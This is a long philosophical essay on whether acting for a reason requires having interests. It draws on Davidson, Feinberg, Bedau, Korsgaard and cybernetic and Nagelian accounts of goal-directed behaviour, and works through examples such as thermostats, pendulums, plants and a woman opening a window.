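# Whether Acting for a Reason Requires Having Interests

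## Causes, reasons and the claim about interests

Stout (2010), in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you to do*, compares two explanations. The reason a soufflé collapses is that someone opened the oven door at the wrong time, and the reason John collapses onto the sofa is that a long day at work has worn him out. The explanations look much alike, yet John did something, while the soufflé merely underwent something. Explaining this difference is the task of the philosophy of action.

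One answer appeals to interests, meaning a stake in how things turn out. An evening can go well or badly for John, and lying down will do him good, whereas nothing is good or bad for a soufflé, even if the cook cares how it turns out. On this view, having a stake turns a cause of movement into a motive. The view is natural, but it is hard to assess when stated this loosely, because "reason" and "agent" each have more than one use and an argument can go wrong by switching between uses.

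The wording of an explanation does not show whether it gives someone's reason for acting or only a cause. Stout turns both explanations into inferences (the door opened too soon, so the soufflé collapsed; John was worn out, so he lay down) and then writes out the rough rule behind each. Both rules can contain the word "should", since we can say that, other things being equal, the soufflé should collapse. The sentence "John collapsed because he was exhausted" also does not guarantee that he acted. It would still be true if he had fainted from exhaustion, in which case his collapse, like the soufflé's, would not be an action.

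Stout develops an idea of Kant's to distinguish acting for a reason from merely being caused to do something. Iron responds to moist air by rusting, but it doesn't respond to the rule that iron rusts in moist air. If scientists rewrote the rule, the iron would rust as before. A law-abiding person responds both to her circumstances and to what the law requires in them, so when the law changes, her behaviour changes too. This distinction doesn't assume that anything is good or bad for the person. It may not be the right distinction, but it is an alternative to the appeal to interests, so we can't justify that appeal merely by saying that no other answer comes to mind.

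### Explanatory, motivating and normative reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce childhood obesity, that is a normative reason for a government to impose one. A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which an agent acts. Suppose the ministers bring in the tax because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing childhood obesity is still a reason for the tax, but it isn't what moved them, or isn't all that moved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, which gives this example, adds explanatory reasons. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains the behaviour, whether or not the agent acted in the light of it.

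Othello shows why motivating and explanatory reasons need separating. He kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her unfaithfulness, although it never took place. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. He has no normative reason, because nothing justifies the killing, at least on the view that such reasons depend on the facts and not on what the agent believes. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, quoted in the encyclopedia, warns against treating normative and motivating reasons as separate sorts of thing. He thinks people use one notion of a reason to answer different questions.

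A soufflé's collapse has only an explanatory reason, so the claim about interests has to be about motivating reasons. Two arguments for that claim fail because they link behaviour to an interest without showing that the interest moved anyone. The first is that a person's interests often explain what she does. This is true, but they can explain it without being her reason. Low blood sugar, which is bad for her, may explain why she snapped at a colleague, but her blood sugar was not a consideration she acted on. The second argument is that interests give people normative reasons. The fact that smoking will shorten a man's life is a reason for him to stop, but he may stop because his daughter dislikes the smell.

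### Agents in the wide and the narrow sense

In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman defends a wide use of the word "agent". He defines acting as causing some kind of change. Whatever causes the change is the agent, and whatever undergoes it is the "patient". Chemists use "agent" literally in this sense when they apply it to an acid that dissolves a metal plate. The sun is likewise an agent when it melts butter, as is the wind when it bends branches. Agent and patient are roles rather than kinds of being, so a boxer can be both, as the agent of the punches he lands and the patient of those he takes.

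Hyman uses the meanings of verbs to argue against the many philosophers who would call this loose talk, or a habit of seeing minds everywhere. If action as such involved intention, "grind" would have to mean one thing when a cook grinds meat and another when a bird's gizzard grinds seeds, but it means the same in both cases. People do assume that a man who has built a shed knew what he was doing, and don't assume this about wasps that have built a nest, but they base this on what they know about men and wasps, not on the word "build". Hyman concludes that confining agency to human beings is "absurdly provincial". In *Agents, Actions and Reasons*, Alvarez mentions a related view, which she and Hyman defended together in 1998, that an action is an agent's causing of an event and is not itself an event.

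If "agent" has this wide sense, the acid is a counterexample to the claim that every agent has interests. Hyman holds that causing change is not in itself intentional or purposeful, so his definition leaves room for a narrower question about agents that act intentionally or purposefully. Most philosophers of action use "agent" in this narrower sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) did much to found the modern subject, and Donald Davidson in his early work both held that acting intentionally is the same thing as acting for a reason.

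Where the narrow sense begins is less clear. O’Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, approaches the boundary from below. She imagines a bee that senses nectar and goes on trying to fly towards it in spite of plentiful evidence that something impassable is in the way. She takes the bee's failure as a clue to what an intentional agent needs:

- behaviour flexible enough to cope with obstacles;
- the ability to revise its information in the light of new information;
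- desires, or states like desires, which it can suppress when the goal is out of reach;
- some independence from the desires that biology or a designer has given it.

She then describes a computer that seems to meet these conditions through chance mechanisms. In a certain informational state, it has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire-like state its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on that state. O'Brien doubts that this is enough, because the computer's parts produce the behaviour but it is not clear that the computer itself controls anything.

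Two more of O'Brien's cases affect how the claim about interests should be worded. A cat stalking a pigeon sees a dog and retreats. A child reaching for an apple stops because the apple is her friend's. The child treats that fact as a reason not to take the apple, whereas the cat, as O'Brien describes her, treats nothing as a reason and acts as she does because she finds the pigeon desirable and the dog threatening. O'Brien argues that both belong in the general category of intentional agents. If she is right, a creature can have motives without being able to recognise reasons, and a claim about what agents must have should cover both. The claim also should not take the human adult as its only model. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, holds that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of anything simpler.

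### Davidson's account and the force of "because"

In the 1950s many philosophers denied that reasons were causes. They would have said that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, does not name a cause of his kneeling. Anscombe allowed that there are mental causes. Alvarez's examples of what Anscombe had in mind are marching up and down because martial music excites you and jumping because a face at the window frightens you. But if you jump because you want a book from a high shelf, Anscombe thought it a mistake to call that reason a cause of your jumping.

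Davidson disagreed in a paper of 1963, "Actions, Reasons and Causes", and his view became the dominant one. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, divides it into two claims:

1. An agent's reason for doing something consists of a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that what she is doing is an action of that kind.
2. This pair of attitude and belief causes the action.

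Davidson's term "pro attitude" covers wants and urges as well as moral convictions, tastes and loyalties, so "desire" can replace it only if taken broadly. The pro attitude and the belief together rationalise the action, in the sense that they show what the agent saw in it. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar outside. He wanted the light on and believed that flipping the switch would turn it on. He had no wish to alert a burglar and didn't know one was there. For Davidson, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event under two descriptions. The man's desire and belief rationalise it only under the first description, which is why he turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally.

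Davidson's argument for the further claim that the desire and the belief are causes starts from the observation that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman is in a waiting room that smells of fresh paint. She would like to be rid of the smell, and she knows that opening the window would help. She also sees that a stranger across the room is sweating, and she would like him to be more comfortable. She opens the window for the stranger, and would have put up with the smell if only her own comfort were at stake. The smell gave her a reason to open the window, but it was not why she opened it.

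In a second version, the smell moved her to open the window. She has the same two desires and the same beliefs, and each desire fits the action as well as it did before. The only difference is that "she opened it *because* of the smell" is now true. Davidson proposes that this "because" is causal, so a different desire caused the action in each version.

Davidson's opponents replied that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern, so that once you see the stranger sweating, you see the point of opening the window. That is true, and Davidson accepted it. But in both versions the smell also fits the action into a pattern, so the pattern cannot pick out the reason on which she acted. Speaks observes that Davidson's case for causation rests mainly on the lack of a real alternative. Such an argument is only as strong as the case against the alternatives. Non-causal theories still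 have defenders, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers reject them and that Davidson's criticism has been the most influential.

The account gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for acting intentionally, because a desire can also produce the right movement in the wrong way, for instance by making someone's hand shake. *Reasons for Action* (2011) also objects that the account makes the place of the agent's own reasons hard to understand. Othello's case suggests one source of this difficulty. If asked for her reason, the woman will mention the stranger's discomfort, not a state of her own mind. It helps to distinguish her motivating reason, which is the consideration that the stranger is hot, from her motive, which is a cause that moves her towards an outcome, here his being cooler. Someone can accept Davidson's point about causes and still hold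 that reasons are considerations.

Davidson's two claims do not mention interests. A pro attitude need not aim at anything that would benefit its owner, or even at anything he thinks worthwhile. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing. The theory of agency that grew out of Davidson's account holds that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation, which means that states such as desires and beliefs would cause the right movements in the right way. The theory does not mention whether anything is good or bad for that being.

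Someone who thinks acting for a reason requires having interests can therefore respond to Davidson's account in two ways. She can say that it is incomplete and add interests as a further condition. Or she can say that it already includes this condition, because nothing counts as a desire unless its owner has a stake in something. The second response makes the dispute about what desires are. It implies that a machine with the right wiring but no stake in anything would have no desires, only states that outwardly resemble them.

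### The interest requirement

The claim at issue can now be put exactly.

> *The interest requirement*: only a thing with interests can have motives or act for reasons.

"Interest" here means any stake in an outcome, whether the outcome would leave a thing better or worse off, it matters from the thing's own point of view, or the thing consciously feels that it matters. The requirement is about agents in the narrow sense, so the acid is not an objection to it. Under the requirement, interests are necessary for motives but not sufficient. An oak, for example, is better off with water, but few people would say that it acts for reasons.

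There are two versions.

The claim about interests has a general and a specific version. The general version is that anything that has a motive has some interests. The specific version is that whenever an agent has a motive to bring about or prevent an outcome, that motive draws on the agent's own interest in that outcome.

The specific version entails the general one, but not the other way round. The woman at the window satisfies the general version, since she can be hungry, ill or bored like anyone else. The specific version also requires that her motive for cooling the stranger draw on her own interest in his being cooler, and it is not obvious that she has one. If an interest means some benefit to her, the specific version comes close to psychological egoism, the view that everyone ultimately acts for their own advantage. If it is enough that his comfort matters to her, the specific version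 is much easier to believe but risks being empty, so its defenders need to explain what "matters to her" adds to the fact that she was moved.

Even if the general version is true and every agent has interests, that might be only a correlation. Every vertebrate with a heart has kidneys, but kidneys are not what makes something a heart. Perhaps only living things have so far been complicated enough to have motives, and living things also happen to be the things that fare well or badly. The stronger, explanatory claim is that interests are *what make a cause motivational*. On that claim, if you took away an agent's interests and left its inner workings unchanged, one event would still cause another, but nothing would be done for a reason.

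Interests might even depend on desires. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a thing consists in its getting what it wants. If they are right, everything with desires has interests, so the general version holds for any agent that has desires. But the stronger claim would be false, because interests that come from desires cannot be what turned a cause into a desire.

A single genuine agent with no interests would refute all of these positions. If interests are benefits, a single selfless motive would refute the specific version but not the general one. Finding interests in every known agent would support the general version, but would not by itself establish the stronger claim, because the correlation and the backwards explanation predict the same result.

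### Five cases

The following cases differ in whether anything looks like a goal, whose good the behaviour serves, and whether the thing can treat a fact as a reason.

- *The marble.* Someone releases a marble inside a bowl and it rolls to the bottom. It ends up there from any starting point, and goes back there after a nudge, though nothing is at stake for it and nobody needs to mention a goal to explain what it does.
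- *The thermostat.* It switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off again when the room is warm. It has a target, but a householder chose the target, and if the device fails it is the householder who shivers.
- *The bacterium.* It swims towards higher concentrations of sugar, which feeds it, and without food it will die. The benefit is its own, while the idea that it has a reason for swimming, or even a motive, is open to doubt.
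- *The rat.* It presses a lever and gets food. It has learned to press, but the pressing alone leaves open whether it presses because it wants the food or only from habit.
- *The person at the window.* She opens it so that a stranger will be more comfortable. She clearly acts for a reason, and the reason concerns someone else's good.

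## What it means for something to have interests

The word "interest" can stand for two different relations. Something is in a thing's interest if it makes the thing better off. A thing takes an interest in something if it has some attitude towards it, such as wanting or fearing it. A vaccination is in a dog's interest, although the dog would escape the needle if it could. The same dog may take a keen interest in chocolate, which can poison it. Water is in an oak's interest, but the oak presumably has no attitudes and so takes an interest in nothing.

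Neither relation fits easily into the claim that interests turn causes into motives. A benefit can make no difference to behaviour, as when a vaccination will do a dog good but that good doesn't draw the dog towards the needle. Taking an interest does make a difference. But a dog that takes an interest in chocolate already wants it, or is in a state close to wanting it, so the interest may just be the motive itself. To support the interest requirement, an account of interests has to avoid both problems.

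### Good for a plant but not for a vortex

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, analyses what it is for one thing to be good for another. He needs the analysis because he holds that behaviour has a goal only if it is, roughly, of value to something. On his account, "X is good for Y" amounts to three claims:

1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests, or a good of its own.
2. Y's good does not depend on any value that a third party places on Y.
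3. X promotes Y's interests, or is at least part of what they consist in.

A plant has interests, such as surviving and flourishing, and would have them even if nobody cared about it. Water is good for the plant because it promotes those interests. Polish is not good for a silver teapot in this sense, because only the owner benefits from the shine.

Bedau contrasts the plant with the vortex that forms in a bathtub as it drains. Each lasts only as long as it keeps getting water, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex, because the vortex has no interests for the water to promote. Helping a thing to exist or to last is therefore not the same as benefiting it. If it were, everything would have interests, because everything lasts longer in some conditions than in others. A snowman, for example, would have an interest in freezing weather. The general version of the interest requirement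 would then be trivially true, because nothing could fail to meet it.

The analysis does not explain why the plant has interests and the vortex has none. Bedau says that people, other animals and even plants have interests, while sticks, stones, specks of dust and solar systems do not. He says that most people seem to share this view and that explaining it would take a theory of value. The three claims therefore give no reason to reject the suspicion that a plant is only a very complicated vortex.

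One could also doubt, more generally, that anything in nature is really good or bad for anything. Bedau quotes the philosopher J. B. Callicott, who holds that observers project value onto things, so if all consciousness vanished there would be no good or evil. Bedau replies that calling water good for plants is not an ethical judgement, since it has nothing to do with justice or rightness, and that people can investigate empirically what makes a plant healthier. He also replies that his theory only links goals to value, so someone who thinks we project value can say that we project goals too. A defender of the interest requirement should be wary of this second reply. If observers project interests, and interests are what make causes motivational, then whether the woman at the window acted for a reason depends on how someone else regards her.

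### Three accounts of who has interests

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that only beings with interests can have rights, so he needs an account of interests. He begins with the Taj Mahal. People may have a duty to keep it in repair, but they don't do so for the building's own sake, because it has none. Feinberg suspects that this is because the building has no "conative life", meaning that nothing in it strives for anything. He thinks interests must somehow come from strivings.

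His first list of strivings includes wishes and unconscious drives, but also latent tendencies, directions of growth and natural fulfilments, and a tree has all three of these. When he turns to trees, he uses a stricter account, on which interests consist of desires and aims, and both require something like belief. A creature wants a thing because it seems to have some feature the creature is after, or because the creature expects it to lead to something else it is after. If something came into existence already "wound up" to pursue a feature, that propensity would not be a desire. On this account a creature without a mind has no interests, while many of the higher animals have them, because they have appetites and rudimentary purposes. The stricter account may be right, but it depends on the premise that interests consist only of desires and aims, which the first list did not assume.

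A biological account of interests starts from how a thing came to be organised as it is. Fyfe (2023), in *Constructing Our Moral World*, describes the selected-effects theory of functions, which he associates with Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan. On this theory, roughly, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. If cacti have spines because spiny ancestors were eaten less by grazing animals, then the spines' function is to keep those animals off. The biological account adds that a thing whose parts have such a history has ends, and that whatever helps or hinders those ends is good or bad for it. These ends don't depend on anyone's wishes, including the cactus's. The account also explains why the vortex has no such ends, since its shape is not the result of earlier vortices of that shape leaving more descendants.

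Its weakness is that two things could be exactly alike and differ in whether they have interests. Suppose a freak chemical accident produces a cactus that is molecule for molecule like the one beside it. On this view, because the new cactus has no ancestors, its spines have no function and drought is not bad for it, though both plants shrivel in the same way. A defender can accept this or look for the source of interests in what an organism does now. Fyfe takes the second approach. He modifies a rival theory, on which a part's function is its role in the system that contains it, and stresses that organisms are organised in a special self-reflexive way. Whether self-maintenance can be a source of interests is a large, separate question.

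On sentience accounts, only a being that can feel has interests. In a passage reprinted in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham asks what could justify abandoning a "sensitive being" to a tormentor, and doubts that a lack of reason or speech could. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, takes sentience to be the capacity for positive or negative feelings, which include thirst, loneliness, pride and relief as well as pleasure and pain. On a sentience account, a plant can be healthy or sick, but neither state is good or bad for it because it feels nothing.

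Sentience can be required for having interests even if some interests are not about how one feels. Feinberg imagines that someone spreads a lie about him in a remote part of the country, where hundreds of people come to despise him without his ever finding out. He thinks this harms him. He argues that if he did find out, his distress would make no sense unless he had lost something besides his peace of mind. The view that only feelings matter would also be a problem for the specific version of the interest requirement. Someone may work to protect her good name among people she will never meet, for its own sake and not for any feeling it brings her. She has a motive, but on this view she has no interest in that outcome for the motive to draw on.

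### Five test cases

The table shows whether each thing would have interests of its own if the account at the head of the column were right.

| Case | Wants and aims | Selective history | Felt experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tractor that needs oil | No | Yes, if a designer's choices count as selection | No |
| A plant | No | Yes | No, assuming that plants feel nothing |
| A synthetic organism, such as an engineered bacterium | No | Yes, if inherited parts or design are enough | No, assuming that it feels nothing |
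| A newborn infant | Perhaps an interest in avoiding pain; others are still emerging | Yes | Yes |
| A company | Only those of its members | Unclear | Only those of its members |

Feinberg separates two meanings of "need". A thing may need something to reach a goal or do its job, or it may need something in the sense that going without would harm it. His example is a car, which needs petrol and oil to run, though an empty tank is no tragedy for the car. A tractor likewise needs oil only to do its job, so it doesn't follow that oil is in the tractor's interest.

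The biological account has more trouble with the tractor. Engineers fit oil pumps because engines with pumps of that kind don't seize up. If deliberate choice counts as selection, the pump has a selective history, and a tractor made of such parts has ends. A defender could insist that only natural selection counts, but she would need a reason. If her reason is that the tractor isn't alive, she still has to explain what it is about life that matters. Nor is it enough to say that the tractor's goals are derived, meaning that it has them only because someone gave them to it. Farmers bred wheat for bread, and on the biological account a fungus still harms the wheat itself. A defender could instead accept that tractors have a good of their own and add that nobody is obliged to care about it. That may be harmless in ethics, but the thermostat would then meet the interest requirement as easily as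 the rat, and having interests could no longer help explain why a person has motives and a thermostat has none.

Plants are a problem for Feinberg's view. When a gardener pinches off a bush's dead flowers so that it will produce more, people say the bush is flourishing, although she has thwarted its tendency to set seed. Feinberg infers that people who call a plant flourishing mean that their own interest in it is doing well. But people also say that weeds flourish, though nobody wants them. Feinberg concedes this and attributes it to irony or metaphor. It seems simpler to say that a gardener can see that a thistle is healthy while wishing it were dead. The thistle's health then fits Bedau's second claim, that a thing's good does not depend on what third parties want. This doesn't show that the thistle has a stake that could ever amount to a motive.

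Suppose engineers build a bacterium that makes a drug. On Feinberg's account and on sentience accounts, it has no interests, whoever made it, because it has no beliefs or feelings. On the biological account, its origin matters. If design counts as selection, the engineers selected some of its parts for making the drug, so making the drug is one of its ends and therefore part of its good. This is true even if the work uses energy that the cell would otherwise spend on growing and dividing. A physically identical cell that had evolved in the wild could have a different good. That is a strange result if interests are supposed to explain what moves a thing, because the same chemistry would be moving both cells.

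Infants clearly have interests on the biological and sentience accounts, but this is less clear on Feinberg's. He doubts that a baby a few hours old has the mental capacities needed for desires. He allows that its capacity for pain may be enough for an interest, and says that its other interests are emerging so quickly that other people can already represent them on its behalf. But if the capacity for pain is enough, interests do not consist only of desires and aims, unless being in pain includes wanting it to stop.

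Companies raise the different question of whether a company's interests are its own or those of its members. Feinberg says that the United States has corporate interests but no wants or beliefs of its own, and that its interests can be analysed into those of its members. Similarly, when a company loses money, the loss is bad for the shareholders and the staff, and the company is not a further victim. A defender of the interest requirement can likewise treat the company's motives as those of the people who run it. If the company has motives of its own, she has to say whether its members' interests are enough to meet the requirement.

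### Working well and having a final good

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes working well from having a final good. A sharp knife is good in the first sense because it does well what knives are for. A final good is something worth having for its own sake, but sharpness isn't worth anything to the knife. Korsgaard asks how there come to be beings for whom things can be good in the second sense as well.

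In *The Human Good*, Korsgaard observes that organisms, unlike artefacts, maintain their own forms, and that this is ordinarily all they do. A knife's function is to cut things for someone, whereas an organism's function is to go on being what it is. Animals do this by moving around, guided by perception. They find what is good for them attractive and pleasant, and what is bad for them unpleasant. In another version of the handout, Korsgaard adds that an animal who didn't would not survive. Pleasure is then a way of perceiving that one is in good condition. A plant can also be in good condition, but it doesn't stay that way by experiencing how it is doing. In *Precis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) concludes that an animal's good is to function well, and that since functioning well is essentially the same thing as the animal's life, life itself is the good for an animal.

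This account explains why health and felt experience usually go together, which the biological and sentience accounts each leave as a coincidence. The account can hold only roughly, because chocolate tastes good to dogs but poisons them, and some tumours don't hurt. The survival argument allows for these exceptions, because it shows that animals whose likes and dislikes were badly wrong would die out, not that every pleasure is a perception of something good.

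*On Having a Good* (2014) goes further and argues that everything good is good for someone. According to its own abstract, this conflicts with a common intuition about populations. Most people would say that a world full of happy people is better than a world full of different, miserable people, but it is hard to say for whom. Even if the thesis is true, it does little to support the specific version of the interest requirement. The woman at the window aims to cool the stranger, which is good for the stranger but need not be good for her.

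An animal that finds food attractive has a concern, in that the food matters from her own point of view. Korsgaard's account therefore ties interests much more closely to motivation than the biological account does. But such an animal is already drawn to the food, so anyone who wants to explain motives by interests has to ask whether the attraction is itself a desire.

### Why interests made of desires cannot explain motives

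The question is most pressing for Feinberg's account. A defender of the interest requirement may want to say that a state inside a creature counts as a desire, and not merely as a cause of movement, because the creature has interests. Suppose she also accepts what Feinberg says about interests. She is then committed to two claims:

1. A state counts as a desire because the creature that has it has interests.
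2. A creature has interests because it has desires and aims.

When a rat that has not eaten for some time presses a lever, a state in its brain makes it press. A researcher might want to know whether this state is a desire for food or only a kind of switch. If the answer depends on whether the rat has an interest in food, she has to find out whether it does. But if having that interest depends on wanting food, or wanting something that food would bring, she has to know already whether the rat wants anything, which is what she was trying to find out.

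This refutes the stronger claim that interests are what make a cause motivational, but not the general version of the interest requirement. It also isn't an objection to Feinberg, who was asking about rights and could assume that some creatures have desires.

She might say that the state is a desire for food because the rat has an interest in staying alive, and that this interest consists of wanting various other things. But she must then explain what makes those other states desires. Her explanation will be circular or regress infinitely unless some states are desires independently of interests, in which case she no longer needs interests to explain what a desire is.

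Bedau faces a similar worry. He explains a thing's goals by what is good for it, while a tradition that perhaps starts with Aristotle explains what is good for a thing by its natural function or end. He replies that a circle arises only for someone who combines the two theories, that it might not arise even then, and that the theories could still be informative if it did. Goals and goods would then belong to a family of ideas that one has to accept or reject together. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that motives and interests always go together, but it does not help someone who claims that interests make a cause motivational, because that claim requires interests to come first.

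Basing interests on felt experience may not avoid the circularity, even though pain seems bad whether or not anyone mentions desires. Wilcox describes the most widely accepted theories of sensory pleasure as "attitudinal". On these theories, a sensation is pleasant because it satisfies a desire for that sensation for its own sake. He discusses a grower who wants to taste a cherry only to find out whether the crop is ripe. The grower gets the taste he wanted, but satisfying that desire gives him no pleasure because he didn't want the taste for its own sake. If this is right, pleasant feelings depend on desires, and an account that bases interests on feelings is still circular because it relies on desires indirectly.

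Wilcox uses the link between pleasure and desire to argue that all sentient beings are agents. Sentient beings have desires, and a desire joined to a belief, or to something that works enough like one, makes up a motivating reason. Like Davidson, he treats the reason as a pair of mental states rather than as the consideration the agent acts on. He also holds the converse, that all agents are sentient. If he is right, every agent has felt experience, which is all a defender of the general version could want. But if attitudinal theories are true, the desires explain the feelings. Wilcox allows that those theories may be mistaken. Someone who takes pleasantness to be a basic quality of experience avoids this circularity, but she then has to explain why a feeling with that quality should move anyone to act.

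The biological account is not circular, because it explains what is good for a cactus without mentioning desires. The problem is that something can be good for a thing without playing any part in moving it to act, as the vaccination example shows.

To support the explanatory claim, an account of interests therefore has to define an interest without relying on wanting, aiming, or feelings that depend on wanting. It has to imply that the vortex has no interests, and it should either imply the same about the tractor or give a reason for including the tractor that doesn't make the requirement trivial. It also has to show how having an interest changes what a cause does in the creature, so that the same wiring without the interest would not be a motive. For the specific version, the creature must have an interest in whatever outcome motivates it, even when that outcome is a stranger's comfort.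 An organism's need to keep itself alive may provide a starting point that doesn't presuppose desire, and caring about an outcome may link interests to behaviour, but the account would still have to show that the caring is more than the desire it is meant to explain.

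## Goal-seeking machines and the argument that a goal needs a beneficiary

An argument for the interest requirement can also start from goals. Anyone with a motive is trying to bring something about or prevent it, and so has a goal. If Bedau is right that a goal requires value to something with interests, there are interests wherever there are motives. His case depends largely on the failure of attempts to define a goal without mentioning anybody's good. The best-known attempt was based on machines that correct their own errors, of which the thermostat is the simplest example.

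### Negative feedback in a heated room

Suppose it is 0°C outdoors and a householder wants her living room at about 20°C. Her thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools to 19°C and off when it warms to 21°C. Every ten minutes the room loses 5% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, or about one degree when the room is near 20°C. The heating adds two degrees in the same time, for a net gain of about one degree. So the room takes about 20 minutes to cool from 21°C to 19°C and about 20 more to warm up again, and the heating runs about half the time.

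Someone then leaves a window ajar, and the loss rises to 7.5%, or about 1.5 degrees every ten minutes. The room now cools by two degrees in about 13 minutes and takes about 40 to warm back up. The heating runs three-quarters of the time, and the room stays between 19°C and 21°C although nobody has touched the thermostat. A timer that turned the heating on for 20 minutes and off for 20 would have worked just as well while the window was shut. With the window ajar, a room on that timer would have drifted down to about 13°C, because the timer runs the same way however cold the room gets.

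The thermostat does better because of feedback. The heating changes the room's temperature, and the temperature controls the heating. The feedback is negative because the correction opposes the error. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, the heating would come on in a warm room and go off in a cold one. The feedback would then be positive, and the room would end up near 40°C or near freezing. Negative feedback has limits. With the door open as well, the loss might reach 12.5%, and the room would settle at 16°C even with the heating on all the time.

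### The proposal that purpose is feedback control

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that purpose in animals and machines is control by negative feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

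"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes machines and organisms in the same terms by considering only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure. Any change in an object that an observer can detect from outside counts as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone's flight is not active. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to something else. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if it is controlled by how far the object still is from that condition.

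Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is random by design, and a gun can be fired at nothing in particular. A clock serves a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful, because reaching the target is intrinsic to how it works. The clock is awkward for the view that ties goals to benefits, because it benefits everyone who reads it, yet on this account its movement has no goal.

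They apply the same idea to people. Someone who decides to take a drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth without choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a brain region that helps coordinate movement, look normal at rest, but when they carry a glass to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

A machine that overcorrects behaves similarly. Suppose each correction is *k* times the current error, so the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If a device starts 8 centimetres to the left of its target and *k* is 0.5, it is next 4 centimetres away, then 2, then 1. If *k* is 2.5, it is next 12 centimetres to the right, then 18 to the left, then 27 to the right. Because of this resemblance, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.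 The resemblance is an analogy, not a test of that suggestion, and it concerns how the hand reaches the mouth rather than why the person wants a drink.

The proposal has difficulty with fast movements. A frog's snap at a fly is over too quickly for the frog to correct its aim on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues still class the snap as purposeful, because they require only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time, and the frog receives its signal before it moves. But if a signal before the movement is enough, correcting errors is not what makes behaviour purposeful.

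The proposal does not make purpose depend on benefit, so it counts a torpedo as having a purpose whether or not hitting the ship is good for anything. Someone who thinks that purposes require interests therefore has to show that purpose requires something more than feedback. The philosopher Hans Jonas later argued that it requires need.

### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a more careful version of this approach in a 1961 book and again in lectures in 1977. As Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel compared it with two rivals. On the intentional view, having a goal involves having it in mind, but tadpoles develop into frogs without having anything in mind. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process has a goal if an internal program, such as one in DNA, guides it to an endpoint. Nagel objected that a program also controls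 the knee-jerk reflex, which has no goal.

Nagel's own view relies on two features of behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if, within limits, the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, gives Nagel's example of the water content of blood, which stays at about 90%. In Bedau's simplified version, when a mammal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), Suppes notes that the knee-jerk reflex lacks persistence.

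The trouble is that the marble in the bowl is both plastic and persistent, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere and returns after a nudge. So is a pendulum that gusts of wind keep disturbing. The likeness to the thermostat goes further than appearances, because for small swings the force on a pendulum's bob is

*F* = −(*mg*/*L*)*x*,

where *x* is how far the bob is from its resting point, *m* is its mass, *L* is the length of the string and *g* is the strength of gravity. A one-kilogram bob on a one-metre string feels a force of about half a newton when it is 5 centimetres to one side and about one newton when it is 10 centimetres away. The minus sign means that the force always points back towards the middle. So the force opposes the error and grows with it, as a correction by negative feedback can do.

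Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the marble is passive, since its energy comes from whoever lifted it. That reply excludes the marble, but not a steel pendulum bob with a battery-powered electromagnet beneath it. This system supplies some of its own energy, yet it is hard to believe that the battery gives it a goal.

Nagel thought that if we accept that marbles and pendulums have goals, the idea of a goal will apply to nearly every process and so be useless. Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C but its sensor reads three degrees too high. It will persistently hold the room at about 17°C, so by these criteria its goal is 17°C and the thermostat is not faulty.

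Another reply is that a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. Bedau rejects this for three reasons. It implies that nothing had goals before there were people. Undiscovered species presumably have goals, though nobody takes an interest in them. And someone can care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving it a goal.

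### Attempts to exclude the pendulum

Nagel's solution was a condition that marbles and pendulums are too simple to meet. The variables that govern the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one does not fix the value of another. Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several interpretations.

Behaviour is not goal-directed just because at least two independent variables affect it. That condition excludes an idealised pendulum, but not a bob hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature both affect how the bob swings, and nobody can work out the temperature from the strength of gravity, yet this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one. Most real pendulums also meet the condition, because variables such as air resistance affect them too.

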